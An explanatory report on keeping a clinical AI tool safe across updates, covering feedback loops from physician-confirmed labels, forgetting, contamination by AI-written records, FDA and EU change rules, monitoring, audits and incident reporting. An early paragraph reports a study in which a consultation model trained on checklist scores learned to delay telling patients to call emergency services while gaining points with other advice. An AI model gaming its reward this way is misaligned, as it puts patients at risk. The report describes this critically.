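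Singh and colleagues propose estimating the clinicians' competence and the value of each recommendation together, using each to estimate the other. They acknowledge that this is circular, and would check the result against patients' outcomes. But outcomes depend on the treatment patients received, so the check has the same difficulty as the studies of intensive care, and they say it needs methods for separating cause from coincidence. They all work for the company Altitude, their figures are hypothetical, and the framework is still being validated.

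A system that learns from approval may learn to produce answers that are approved but wrong. Abou Mrad and colleagues warn that a system trained on scores from an AI judge, a model that grades other models' output, will come to favour errors that the judge misses. In one study they describe, developers trained a model for medical consultations by rewarding it with points from a checklist. The model could delay the decisive instruction, such as calling emergency services, and make up the lost points by adding other advice. Its answers became less appropriate when measured on physicians' criteria that the developers had kept out of training. A physician is a better grader than a checklist, but a tool trained on her acceptances would still be rewarded for wrong suggestions that she tends not to question.

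### Forgetting rare categories

Models that train on one dataset after another tend to lose what they learned earlier, which is called catastrophic forgetting. *MedPEFT-CL* (2025) tested a model that outlines structures in medical images. When the model trained on several sets of images in turn without protection against forgetting, its score, which measures how well its outline overlaps the correct one, fell from 62.57% to 25.25% on chest images and from 91.39% to 58.34% on endoscopy images.

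Theofilou, Thota and colleagues (2025), in *Stable-Drift*, saw forgetting in models trained to recognise COVID-19 on scans from one hospital after another, and *Bi-CRCL* (2026) describes it in models that learn new disease categories in sequence. Limiting how much the model learns is a poor solution. In *What to Preserve, Where to Adapt*, Saqib, Saleem and colleagues (2026) found that changing only a small, deep part of a network for gynaecological images largely preserved its performance on the old task but taught it little of the new one. Changing more of the network improved performance on the new task but sharply increased forgetting.

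These experiments switch between whole tasks, a more abrupt change than retraining on next month's patients. The clot tool would still be at risk for a different reason. Suppose its maker adds a category for a rare cause of breathlessness that affects 10 patients in 5,000, and the tool always misses it. If physicians correct 40% of these errors, the next version will be trained on four examples instead of ten. If they correct fewer, perhaps because they rarely think of the condition either, the category may almost disappear from the data. Missing every case would lower overall accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

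### Records that AI helped to write

Many models, including some that classify patients, learn from clinical notes, and AI now drafts part of those notes. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (He, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 31.5% of US hospitals had already introduced generative AI into clinical work in surveys from 2024. If a drafting program writes "no acute findings" and nobody removes it, a later model may learn from that phrase as if a doctor had written it.

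The researchers simulated this over several generations of models. The first model trained on real reports, and each later one started afresh and trained only on its predecessor's output. With 216,307 radiology reports, the vocabulary shrank from 12,078 distinct words to about 200 by the fourth generation, and the models stopped mentioning masses, nodules and fractures.

In another experiment, performance declined even when models wrote reports on 9,781 real chest x-rays, with each model learning from the previous model's text. The share of reports with "no acute findings" when a serious abnormality was present rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. The results for collapsed lungs are hard to reconcile, since detection fell from 82% to 30% in one analysis, while in another the last model reported the condition in 95.2% of images. Two physicians also edited 100 discharge summaries until they were acceptable.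 They had to change 56.8% of the text from the first model and an average of 87.6% for the third and fourth generations.

The models meanwhile grew more confident in text like their own, so a maker who tested them on recent records would have seen an improvement. Testing the clot tool against confirmed labels gives its maker the same false reassurance.

Training only on a predecessor's output is much harsher than hospital conditions, where people still write much of the record and physicians correct some of the drafts. Adding real data reduced the damage, but adding more synthetic data did not. He et al. conclude that mixing in real data and filtering out poor synthetic text preserves diversity effectively, but this holds better for their images than for their text. With 25% real reports, the text kept 93 distinct words with filtering and 43 without it, both far fewer than in real reports.

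A maker can't know how much real data it has unless it can tell which records AI has influenced. *Ontology-Aware Design Patterns for Clinical AI Systems* (2026) proposes tagging those records before retraining. It lists no known production system that does so, and notes that clinicians may see the tags as surveillance of their judgement.

### What revisions are worth, and the cost of never learning

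Revisions are still quite informative. In the illustration, a suggestion has a 10% chance of being wrong before the physician responds and a 47% chance once she has revised it, since 40 of the 85 revisions correct an error. An expert who re-examined those 85 patients would find 40 of the tool's errors, compared with eight or nine among 85 patients chosen at random. When the categories have an order, as triage levels do, the maker also learns how the tool erred. If a physician changes level 3 to level 2, for example, the tool was nearly right, and the maker knows the direction of its error.

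Revisions can help a maker find cases worth checking, but they are too often wrong to use as the correct answers. Of the 85 revised labels, 45 are wrong, so training the tool on the revisions alone would teach it more errors than corrections.

Confirmed labels are more accurate than the tool's suggestions only if physicians correct more errors than they introduce, which becomes harder as the tool improves. In the lung study by Guo and colleagues, pathologists corrected 26 wrong predictions but changed about 340 correct ones to wrong answers, so their assisted answers would have been worse training labels than the tool's own output. Good physicians working with a weak tool can correct more errors than they introduce. If physicians in the illustration corrected 90% of wrong suggestions and wrongly revised 2% of right ones, the recursion would lower the tool's error from 10% to about 6%.

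Never updating the tool is also unsafe, because patients, treatments and record systems change and a locked model does not adapt. According to ACP Internist, one hospital temporarily switched off its sepsis alerts in the first wave of COVID-19 because the change in patients had altered the pattern of warnings. In a 2020 simulation by Adam and colleagues, a model trained on records from 1996 and 1997 and never updated did much worse over the following two decades than one updated with correct labels, but better than one updated with labels corrupted by its own errors.

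## How to update the tool safely

A locked model goes out of date, and a model gets worse if it retrains on its own errors that physicians accepted. To avoid both problems, the developer needs labels that the tool has not influenced and a test that each new version must pass before physicians rely on it.

### Five ways to keep a tool current

| Option | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the model locked | Every hospital has the version that the maker tested | Accuracy falls as patients, equipment and treatments change |
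| Recalibrate the scores | Needs little new data | Cannot help a model that ranks patients badly |
| Retrain in scheduled batches | Can learn new patterns, and leaves time for testing | The tool ages between releases, and each release may bring new errors |
| Adapt the model to one site | Fits local patients and equipment | Little data at each site, and a separate version to test |
| Learn continuously | Reacts fastest | Nobody checks a change before it affects patients |

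Recalibration is the smallest change. The maker leaves the model alone and adjusts its scores, usually with two numbers, a and b:

log-odds of new score = a + b × log-odds of old score

The log-odds of a score p is ln(p / (1 − p)). Suppose the clot tool moves to the clinic where 2% of patients have a clot instead of 10%, and nothing else differs. Then b is 1 and a is about −1.7, which turns a score of 0.34 into 0.09. The patients stay in the same order, but the tool's suggestions for them can change. If the maker kept the threshold at 0.20, the tool would flag only clinic patients whose old score was about 0.58 or more, and it would miss more clots. The maker therefore has to choose the threshold again and repeat the accuracy test.

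A maker that retrains its tool must decide how much old data to keep. In *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) compared four updating strategies on records from 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes. The model predicted which weeks would bring more than three episodes of very high blood sugar. They divided the patients into six groups by date. After each group, they either left the model unchanged or retrained it on the latest group, on a random sample from all earlier groups, or on all the data so far.

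| Strategy | Average AUC | Gap in sensitivity between the sexes | Gap in sensitivity between age groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 0.61 | 21 points | 16 points |
| Latest group only | 0.61 | 13 points | 17 points |
| Random sample of the past | 0.64 | 17 points | 13 points |
| All past data | 0.65 | 16 points | 12 points |

The random sample was about the same size as the latest group, so its advantage probably came from covering a longer period. Bilionis and colleagues conclude that retraining on the latest group alone consistently widened the gaps between groups of patients. Their averages support this for age but not for sex, where that strategy had the smallest gap. Every AUC is low, so the results are more useful for comparing strategies than for predicting how a usable tool would perform. The labels came from glucose monitors, so no feedback loop could arise. The simulations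 on intensive care records did include a feedback loop, and they also favoured keeping all the old data.

Adapting the model to one site makes sense when a hospital's patients or equipment are unusual. But few hospitals see enough patients with clots to measure the sensitivity of their own version precisely. A site whose physicians accept nearly all of the model's suggestions would also supply the worst labels for adapting it.

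Continuous learning has the same problem with labels and leaves no time to find it. Zhu (2026), in *From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis*, warns that when software that outlines structures in medical images updates from a single, possibly mistaken correction, the effects can spread beyond the region the clinician edited. In Zhu's view, adaptation should be bounded and reversible, and a lesson from one case should carry over to others only if different readers would make the same correction. Zhu's argument covers only outlining, but requiring agreement between readers would suit classification too.

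For the clot tool, scheduled retraining is the most sensible default, with recalibration in between if the scores drift.

### Labels that the tool has not shaped

The maker should first collect answers that physicians give before they see the tool's suggestion. The physician enters a category, the tool then shows its own, and she may change hers. Her final answer guides the patient's care, and her first answer goes to the maker. In the illustration, these unaided answers contain fewer errors than the confirmed labels, and their errors do not follow the tool's pattern of errors. However, entering a first answer takes time, and a physician who knows that a suggestion is coming may enter hers carelessly.

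The maker also needs independent labels for a random sample of patients, from scans, follow-up or a panel that has not seen the suggestions. The sample has to include suggestions that physicians accepted, because in the illustration they accepted 60 of the tool's errors. Reviewers could check every revised suggestion and a random third of the accepted ones. Each accepted case they checked would then count three times in training, to represent the accepted cases they did not check.

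The rough calculation used earlier for feedback loops can also estimate how much independent labels would reduce the tool's error. In that calculation, the error of each new version is the error in its labels plus 0.035 from imperfect learning. The table shows where the tool's error settles if a random share of patients have independent labels, which are assumed to be always right, and the rest have ordinary confirmed labels.

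| Illustration: share of patients with better labels | Error if these are unaided first answers | Error if these are independent labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9% | 18.9% |
| 25% | 15.1% | 12.3% |
| 50% | 12.8% | 8.3% |
| All | 10.0% | 3.5% |

Independent labels for a quarter of the patients help slightly more than unaided answers for half of them. Unaided answers alone can at best keep the tool at its original 10%.

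### Recording why physicians revise

A short menu could let physicians record why they overrode a suggestion. The maker could then consider adding an input when the record lacked something the physician knew, send differences of judgement for independent review, and exclude entries from training if they were provisional or followed a local rule. Few physicians are likely to tick a box saying they were unsure, so revisions made because of uncertainty would still need an independent check.

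The content of a correction can greatly affect how a language model responds. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave AI systems based on language models 300 hospital and teaching cases, releasing the evidence in stages and asking for a decision at each one. They stopped each system at its first serious error and let it continue from there after different kinds of feedback. One was a bare rejection, which told the system only that its decision was not accepted and that it should reconsider. Another was a structured correction, which gave the problem, the right action and the reason. Reviewers with clinical backgrounds judged the results for 150 errors.

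| Result | After a bare rejection | After a structured correction |
|---|---|---|
| The system repaired the error at the next stage | 24.8% | 73.6% |
| It repaired the error, and its next decision was defensible and not potentially unsafe | 15.0% | 56.0% |
| It made a new, unrelated and potentially unsafe decision within two stages | 19.7% | 30.2% |

The same correction written as ordinary prose repaired 72.6% of errors, so the format hardly mattered. The rise in new unsafe decisions is harder to explain, but Chen and colleagues suggest that the systems kept following a correction after new evidence had made it outdated. After a structured correction, 21% of the new unsafe problems involved claims that the current evidence did not support, compared with 13% after a bare rejection.

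These corrections applied only within a single case. The researchers did not retrain the models or test whether correcting an error for one patient prevented the same error in the next. A model like the clot tool's, which takes vital signs and a main complaint, could not process a reason. The reasons are still useful to the maker's staff, who decide what to do with each revision.

### Testing the new version on protected data

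The maker trains the new version on the newly labelled records and the old ones, including those from before the tool was introduced. The maker then needs test patients whose records the developers have never used. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends drawing test data mostly from sites that supplied no training data, and keeping developers away from the test data.

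Reusing a test set makes it more likely that an inaccurate version will pass by luck. Suppose a maker tests 20 candidate versions on the same patients, and each is slightly too inaccurate to release. If each has a 1 in 40 chance of passing by luck, and their errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The FDA asks makers who plan to reuse test data how they will prevent this bias. Limiting the number of candidates and adding new patients to the test set before each release would both help.

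The test labels also have to be independent of the old version's suggestions. Suppose that in the illustration the new version corrects 50 of the old version's 100 errors and makes 30 new ones, so it is right for 920 patients instead of 900. If the maker tested both versions against labels from physicians who had seen the old version's suggestions, the old version would score 91.5% and the new one about 87.8%. The maker would reject the better version, mainly because the physicians had accepted 30 of the 50 errors that it corrects. The FDA touches on this problem when it asks whether errors in an imperfect reference standard are independent of the device's errors or tend to coincide with them.

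### How much accuracy a new version may lose

Suppose the new version's only improvement is fewer false alarms, 70 instead of 90. Among the 100 patients with a clot, it finds three that the old version missed and misses three that the old version found, so sensitivity stays at 90%.

No test can show that two versions are exactly equal, so the maker sets a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss it is prepared to accept. It releases the new version only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference in sensitivity (new minus old) lies above minus the margin. When both versions classify the same patients and do about equally well, the interval extends on either side of the measured difference by roughly

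1.96 × √(D / n)

where n is the number of test patients with a clot and D is the share of them on whom the versions differ, here 0.06.

| Illustration: test patients with a clot | Measured difference | 95% interval, in points | Margin of 1 point | Margin of 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | −1.5 to +1.5 | Fails | Passes |
| 5,000 | 0 | −0.7 to +0.7 | Passes | Passes |

In the first row, the new version fails the stricter test even though it found as many clots as the old version, because the study was too small to rule out a loss of more than a point. To find 5,000 patients with clots, the maker would need 50,000 breathless patients or a large store of old cases. Testing against a small margin is therefore expensive, which gives makers a reason to choose a larger one.

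Small permitted losses can also add up. Suppose the maker compares each version only with the one before it, with a margin of 1 point. Sensitivity could fall from 90% to 85% over five updates, although every version passed. The tool would then miss 15 clots per 1,000 patients instead of 10.

Such a run is unlikely if the maker applies the test strictly, because a version that is truly a point worse passes only about once in 40 times. But with 5,000 clots in the test set, a version half a point worse passes about three times in ten. If the maker ignored the interval and only required the *measured* loss to be under 1 point, a version that was truly a point worse would pass half the time.

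The FDA recommends comparing each new version with the original as well as with the one before it. In one of its examples, the maker of an intensive care monitor may retrain it to reduce false alarms, as long as its sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original device's. If versions were compared only with the original, a tool that had improved from 90% to 94% could fall to 89% and still pass, so a careful maker would also compare each version with the best so far.

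### Subgroups and errors in new places

An update can leave average accuracy unchanged and still move the errors to other patients. In the diabetes study, up to 7% of predictions changed from one retraining to the next. Bilionis and colleagues counted a child's predictions as unstable if more than a fifth of them changed. This happened for 4.2% of older children and 1.3% of younger ones, and for 5.4% of children from lower-income households and 3.6% from higher-income ones. These differences are small for a study of 496 people, but accuracy measures did not always reveal them. Models with nearly the same accuracy also disagreed with each other on roughly 20% to 32% of predictions.

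Researchers tried withholding predictions for patients unlike those in the training data. This generally improved accuracy for the remaining patients, but children from poorer households were denied predictions more often, so a maker that adds such a rule should check which patients the rule leaves out.

New errors can also make physicians less effective at correcting the tool. Suppose physicians have learned where the clot tool tends to go wrong. After the update, they correct 40% of the 50 old errors that remain but none of the 30 new ones, which fall among patients for whom the tool used to be reliable. Their correction rate drops from 40% to 25%. If they still wrongly revise 5% of right suggestions, they produce 894 right labels, compared with 895 before the update, even though the tool itself is right for 20 more patients. They would have produced 906 if they had caught the new errors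 as often as the old ones.

The simplest measure of this risk is the share of patients whom the old version classified correctly and the new one does too, here 870 of 900, or 96.7%. It depends on the threshold, which is awkward for tools that rank patients by risk. Ötles, Denton and Wiens (2023), in *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility*, therefore compare pairs of patients, one with the condition and one without:

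rank-based compatibility = pairs that both versions order correctly / pairs that the old version orders correctly

Their example of 11 patients has 30 such pairs. The old model classifies 9 patients and orders 26 pairs correctly, while the new model gets 10 patients and 28 pairs right. But the new model misclassifies one of the 9 patients the old model got right and reverses one of the 26 pairs, so its rank-based compatibility is 25/26, or 96%.

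The lowest possible compatibility is (old AUC + new AUC − 1) / old AUC when the new model's AUC is at least as high as the old one's. If both models have an AUC of 0.90, compatibility can be as low as 0.89, so the new model could reverse up to 11% of the pairs that the old one ordered correctly. The researchers also penalized such reversals when training a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. This raised compatibility by 0.019 (interval 0.005 to 0.035) without a significant loss of AUC.

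That is a small gain, and Ötles and colleagues measured how well the models ranked patients, not how clinicians performed with them. They argue for compatibility based on earlier studies in which people worked less well with a model that made mistakes where it had previously been accurate. Compatibility should not be an absolute rule, because a maker that rejected every version with a new mistake might have to forgo a much better one. A sensible compromise is to set a minimum level of compatibility, examine each newly missed clot, and tell physicians which kinds of patients the new version handles differently.

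### Releasing in stages, with a way back

The new version should first run silently beside the old one. In the illustration, the two would disagree on 80 patients in 1,000. To learn which version is right more often, reviewers need independent labels only for those 80, because the versions are right or wrong together on the other 920. Labeling only those 80 doesn't measure how accurate either version is overall.

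The maker can then release the new version to one department, and to the others if nothing goes wrong. The screen should show the version number, and physicians should hear about the change before they use the new version.

To be able to reverse an update, the maker has to keep the old version and its threshold ready for use and decide beforehand what would trigger a return to it. The trigger depends on monitoring that can detect a decline in performance during clinical use. The old version may no longer work if the hospital has changed its equipment or record system, so the maker should keep testing it on current data. Each stored label should also include the number of the version that the physician saw, so that after withdrawing a faulty version, the maker can exclude the labels it influenced from the next round of training.

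### Change control plans in the United States

Predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) rest on section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. They cover changes that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, for which a maker would otherwise need a new submission. The FDA first issued its final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024. The current version, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, a summary by two lawyers, describe its three parts:

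1. The *description of modifications* lists a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test, such as better performance after retraining, compatibility with more equipment, or improved results for a particular group of patients.
2. The *modification protocol* sets out, for each change, how the maker will collect data, retrain, test and release the new version. It includes the acceptance criteria and the conditions for going back.
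3. The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and together with the others, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

The maker has to say whether a person takes part in each update or the software updates itself, whether every hospital gets the same version, and how often updates will occur. In a webinar on the earlier version, the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), officials said that plans are optional and can cover devices that learn continuously. For automatic updates, they advised makers to limit what may change and to talk to the agency before submitting.

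If the maker follows the plan exactly, it only has to record the update in its quality system. A change outside the plan usually needs a new submission, and so does a planned change made by another method. The FDA illustrates the boundary with hypothetical devices:

| Device | Change that the plan covers | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care monitor | Fewer false alarms, with sensitivity inside the margin | A claim to predict deterioration before it begins |
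| Skin-lesion software | Two more smartphones whose cameras meet the specification | A heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients |
| Ventilator software | Retraining for one group of patients at certain sites | The same retraining with a different reference standard |
| Software that checks feeding tubes on x-rays | Higher sensitivity, and more x-ray machines | Detecting a collapsed lung on the same images |

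The ventilator example also applies to feedback loops. A maker that promised independent labels but used physicians' confirmed labels because they were cheaper would have departed from its plan. A device that departs from its plan can count as adulterated and misbranded, and the FDA can seize it or seek an injunction. If a new version fails its acceptance criteria because of a problem in the plan, the maker must record the failure and must not release the version.

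The FDA recommends that the labelling mention the plan and, after each update, describe what changed, the data behind the change and the device's current performance. Changing the plan generally requires a new submission. To keep differences between products from accumulating, the FDA also requires another maker that uses the device as its predicate to compare its own product with the version from before any changes under the plan, unless the agency has separately cleared a later version.

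The agency sets no general margin, and its monitor example uses a letter in place of a number. The strictness of a plan therefore depends on what the maker proposes and the reviewer accepts. Experience of updating under these rules is also limited. Bilionis and colleagues, citing earlier research, note that few approved AI devices report any retraining after release.

### A short plan for the clot tool

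A real plan would be far longer, but the main entries for the invented tool might look like this.

| Illustration | Entry in the plan |
|---|---|
| Planned change | Retrain once a year with the same inputs, to reduce false alarms, and reset the threshold if necessary |
| Type of update | Staff approve each release, and every hospital gets the same version |
| Outside the plan | New inputs such as physicians' notes, use in clinics, a ranked list of causes, automatic updates |
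| Training labels | Scan or three months' follow-up for a random quarter of new patients, and physicians' unaided first answers for the rest |
| Test set | 1,200 patients with a clot and 10,800 without, from hospitals that supplied no training data, all with a scan or follow-up |
| Sensitivity | Interval entirely above −2 points against both the original and the latest version |
| Specificity | Higher than the original's, with an interval entirely above zero |
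| Subgroups | Interval for sensitivity entirely above −3 points for men and for women |
| Compatibility | Right for at least 98% of the patients whom the latest version classified correctly |
| Release | One month of silent running, three months in one department, then everywhere |
| Way back | Return to the previous version if the first department's results fall below a set limit |
| Information for users | Version number on the screen, and notes on which patients get different suggestions |
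| Impact assessment | Benefit: fewer unnecessary scans. Risks: clots missed in new kinds of patients, errors learned from labels, physicians caught out by changed behaviour |

By the rough calculation above, these labels would bring the tool's long-run error to about 8.4%, compared with 18.9% if the maker trained on confirmed labels alone. The test set is large enough that a version as sensitive as the original would pass the sensitivity test about four times in five.

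The new version described earlier would pass the sensitivity and specificity tests but fail the compatibility test, because it gets right only 96.7% of the cases the old version got right. The maker could train another candidate with a penalty for errors on those cases, but could not lower the compatibility limit to accept this version without going back to the FDA.

### European rules on systems that keep learning

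Under the EU's AI Act, the maker of a high-risk system must repeat the conformity assessment, the check that comes before sale, after any substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn in use, Article 43(4) exempts changes to the system and its performance that the maker determined at the first assessment and described in the technical documentation. The act's definition of a substantial modification also excludes changes that the maker planned in that assessment, so a yearly release of a locked model could be exempt too. This resembles the American plan, but Article 43(4) does not require a protocol or impact assessment for each change.

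Article 15(4) requires makers of systems that continue to learn after sale to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the input for future operations, and to take suitable measures against any feedback loops that remain. A wrong suggestion that a physician accepts and the tool then learns from seems to fit this description. The article does not specify which measures are enough. Recording physicians' unaided first answers and getting independent labels for a random sample would be a reasonable response, and the maker could use the tool's measured error over successive versions as evidence that these measures work.

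Article 15(4) might not cover a locked model that its maker retrains once a year, if the article is read narrowly, although yearly retraining on confirmed labels creates the same feedback loop more slowly. Article 10 helps close this gap by requiring makers to examine their training data for biases, especially where a system's outputs influence later inputs.

These requirements take effect for medical devices at the same time as Article 14. Until then, updates fall under the Medical Device Regulation, which has no comparable procedure for approving future changes in advance. A maker that sells the clot tool in both markets could therefore have an authorised plan in the United States and still need its European notified body to approve the same update.

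## Monitoring the tool in use and handling errors

Even a well-tested version can fail in a particular hospital, because patients, equipment and physicians' habits change between releases. The maker sees little of this, so the hospital has to monitor the data going into the tool, how physicians respond to its suggestions, and how often the final category is right.

### What to measure and how often

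Monitoring starts with a log. *DEPLOYR* (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023) describes the system that Stanford's hospitals built. Each time a model runs, the software stores the output with the patient's identifier, the time and the inputs. Another program later looks up what happened, such as a test result or a readmission, and pairs it with the stored output. A dashboard shows accuracy, calibration and changes in the inputs, for all patients and for subgroups. The clot tool's log would also need the version number, the category the physician entered, and the times when the suggestion appeared and when she confirmed it.

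The team tried the system in a silent run of twelve models that predict whether a blood test will be abnormal. Between 11 January and 15 February 2023, all twelve had a lower AUC on live patients than on stored records, by 0.01 to 0.08. The AUC of the sodium model fell from 0.79 to 0.71. Possible reasons include a change in the patients, and inputs that were in the stored records but not yet available when the models ran live. A hospital that used stored records as its baseline would see an apparent decline in the first month, so it should use the silent run as its baseline instead.

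If the invented department sees 1,000 breathless patients a month, a reasonable schedule might be:

| Illustration: measure | How often | What should prompt a closer look |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or implausible inputs | Daily | A sudden rise, such as missing oxygen readings going from 2% to 10% |
| Number of patients flagged | Monthly | Fewer than 156 or more than 204 in 1,000, when the expected number is 180 |
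| Acceptance rate by physician and by group of patients | Monthly | A physician who accepts 50 suggestions in a row |
| Time from suggestion to confirmation | Monthly | A steady fall in the median |
| Accuracy in a random audit | A new sample each month | More errors than a limit set in advance |

The first two measures need no reference standard, so they give the earliest warning. *Safe AI for health and beyond* (Abroshan, Burkhart and colleagues, 2023) describes software that compares recent records with a reference set. One of its methods, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, finds the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of a measurement in the two sets. Another trains a model to tell recent records from reference records, which it can do only if they differ.

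Statistical significance is a poor trigger for these tests. With 1,000 patients in each set, a gap of about 6 percentage points is significant, and with 10,000, so is a gap of 2 points, which may make no difference to the tool. A limit on the size of the change makes more sense. Accuracy can also fall while the inputs stay the same, for instance if a new treatment changes what a given set of readings means. Abroshan and colleagues cite earlier work in which performance deteriorated as early as a year after a model went into use.

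Acceptance rates are more informative for individual physicians than for the whole department, because the department's average of 91.5% can hide physicians who accept every suggestion. But a physician who accepts suggestions at the average rate has about a 17% chance of accepting 20 in a row and a 1% chance of accepting 50, so a few shifts are not enough to draw conclusions. A higher acceptance rate for one group of patients, such as older women, is as ambiguous as a rise in the overall rate, and only an audit can show the reason.

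Review time is also hard to interpret. A physician who confirms in three seconds may not have looked at the chart, or she may have already decided at the bedside. A median review time that falls over several months is better evidence that checking has become less careful. The department should be wary of disciplining individuals over these figures, because physicians could respond by changing a few suggestions just to look careful. Nine in ten of the tool's suggestions are right, so most of those changes would introduce errors.

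### Auditing accepted suggestions

To audit the tool, the department draws a random sample of accepted suggestions and obtains an independent label for each patient. It has to remove the suggestion from both the notes and the screen before anyone assigns these labels.

In the illustration, physicians accept 915 suggestions, of which 60, or 6.6%, are wrong. An audit of 200 acceptances should therefore find about 13 errors. If physicians began to check less carefully, the number would rise, but not by much:

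| Illustration: correction rate | Wrong among accepted suggestions | Expected errors in 200 | Acceptances to audit to notice the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 (baseline) | 60 of 915 (6.6%) | 13 | |
| 0.30 | 70 of 925 (7.6%) | 15 | 4,900 |
| 0.20 | 80 of 935 (8.6%) | 17 | 1,300 |
| 0 | 100 of 955 (10.5%) | 21 | 360 |

The last column gives the number of acceptances needed for an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% significance level, if the department knows its baseline exactly. If the baseline comes from an earlier audit, detecting a fall to 0.20 takes about 2,700 acceptances in each audit. A single audit of 200 can find anywhere from about 6 to 20 errors by chance when nothing is wrong, and it has only about a one in five chance of detecting that the correction rate has halved. At 200 acceptances a month, the department would need six or seven months to notice the change.

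Auditors can estimate the correction rate directly if they also check the revised suggestions. Suppose they examine all 85 and find that 40 were corrections. The 13 errors among 200 acceptances scale up to about 60 among all 915, so physicians corrected 40 of about 100 errors, a rate of about 0.40. The estimate of 60 is imprecise because it is based on only 13 errors, so the correction rate could be anywhere between 0.29 and 0.53.

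Missed clots are much harder to find than false alarms. If physicians correct both kinds of error equally often, the 915 accepted suggestions include about 140 positive ones, of which 54 are false alarms, and 775 negative ones, of which 6 are missed clots. A random sample of 200 would contain about twelve false alarms and one missed clot. Most patients flagged for a clot get a scan anyway, which reveals any false alarm without an audit, so the department should spend its effort on the patients whom the tool and the physician both cleared. Even if the department followed up every one of them, it would need more than a year to notice that physicians were correcting 20% of the missed clots instead of 40%.

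### Errors that leave no record

Follow-up matters because the tool's advice can prevent the test that would show the advice was wrong. Judging the tool only by patients who had the test can therefore distort its measured accuracy, a problem called verification bias. Suppose physicians scan every patient they classify as having a clot and nobody else. The scans find about 90 of the 100 clots, and the tool had flagged 86 of those, so its sensitivity appears to be 96% when it is really 90%. Its specificity is also really 90%, but it appears to be 43% because most of the healthy patients the tool cleared had no scan.

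In *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022) simulated how a model's measured performance changes when outcomes are recorded more often for some patients than for others. Their first simulation used 10,000 patients and a perfectly calibrated model with an AUC of 0.84. The measured AUC was 0.68 when outcomes were recorded mainly for patients who were hard to classify, and 0.91 when they were recorded mainly for those who were easy to classify.

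Models were trained on Stanford records to predict whether three blood tests (haematocrit, troponin and sodium) would come back abnormal. In the simulation, an alert advised the clinician not to order a test whenever a model predicted its result with high confidence. The easiest results to predict then disappeared from the data, leaving the doubtful ones. The measured AUC fell by up to 20% although the models had not changed, so a hospital might have scrapped a successful tool.

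Their remedy is to withhold a small random share of the alerts. The tests in those cases go ahead as usual, and the researchers give each result extra weight to represent the tests that the alerts prevented. If the software withholds 5% of alerts, each such result counts 20 times. They excluded tests that clinicians ordered despite an alert, since those clinicians may have known something about the patient that was not in the record. The weighted estimates recovered the true AUC at every setting, but were less precise when fewer alerts were withheld.

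For the clot tool, the random exceptions would be extra tests for patients it had cleared. Testing 5% of them would add 41 tests per 1,000 patients and find half a clot on average. After 10,000 patients, the department would have done 410 extra tests and found about five clots. Since only one in 20 cleared patients would be tested, each clot found would count as 20, giving the correct estimate of 100 missed clots. But with so few cases, the tool's sensitivity could be anywhere from 79% to 97%.

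Ethics also limits what a department can withhold or add at random, though the simulation study does not discuss this. Withholding advice to skip a blood test does a patient little harm, because he gets the care he would have had without the tool, but withholding a warning of a clot could kill him. Adding scans of the lung arteries exposes patients to radiation, and only about 1 in 80 of those whom the tool clears has a clot. For this tool, telephoning a random sample of cleared patients after three months seems better than scanning them. It would miss clots that cause no trouble, but those matter least. A department that wants to withhold warnings or add scans at random should seek ethics review first, as it would for a trial.

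### Responding to an error

One missed clot is not evidence that the tool has changed, because the tool misses some clots even when it works as intended. The department still has to look after that patient and find out why the physician accepted the suggestion. It has to do more than this if it finds a cluster of similar errors or the tool breaches a monitoring limit.

Suppose the hospital replaces its bedside monitors and the tool starts receiving blank oxygen readings. It treats them as normal, so it clears patients it would have flagged. The department should first suspend the tool, and someone on every shift must have the authority to do so. Suspension is also risky, since physicians in the illustration miss about twice as many clots without the tool as with it. The department should tell staff at once that the suggestions have stopped, so that nobody takes an empty screen to mean that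 the patient is clear.

Returning to the previous version would help if an update had caused the fault, but here the older version would receive the same blank readings. The hospital has to repair the data feed and repeat a short silent run before it turns the tool back on.

Staff can then use the log to trace the affected patients. They restore the missing readings, rerun the tool on everyone it assessed since the monitors changed, and list those whose suggestion changes from "no clot" to "clot". A physician reviews the list, starting with patients who went home without a scan, and the hospital contacts those who may be at risk. This works only if the log holds each patient's inputs and the suggestion the physician saw.

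### Reporting incidents

The American rules for reporting harm from devices are in 21 CFR part 803, and the European ones are in Article 87 of the Medical Device Regulation. The EU's AI Act adds a duty for hospitals.

| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker, US | A death or serious injury that the device may have contributed to, or a malfunction likely to cause one if it recurred | FDA | 30 days, or 5 working days if the public needs urgent protection |
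| Hospital, US | A death | FDA and the maker | 10 working days |
| Hospital, US | A serious injury | The maker | 10 working days |
| Maker, EU | A serious incident | National authority | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for a serious threat to public health |
| Hospital, EU (AI Act) | A serious incident | The maker, then the importer or distributor and the authorities | Immediately |

These rules still apply to an error that a physician has confirmed. The American rule covers deaths in which the device "may have been a factor", and the European definition includes harm that a device caused indirectly. The European Commission's draft guidance on the AI Act takes the same approach, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, and one of its examples is an incorrect medical analysis by an AI system. Before anyone can report the harm,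 the hospital has to recognise that a suggestion contributed to it, and a note that records only the physician's diagnosis will not show this. Part 803 does not apply to software that is exempt from device regulation in the United States.

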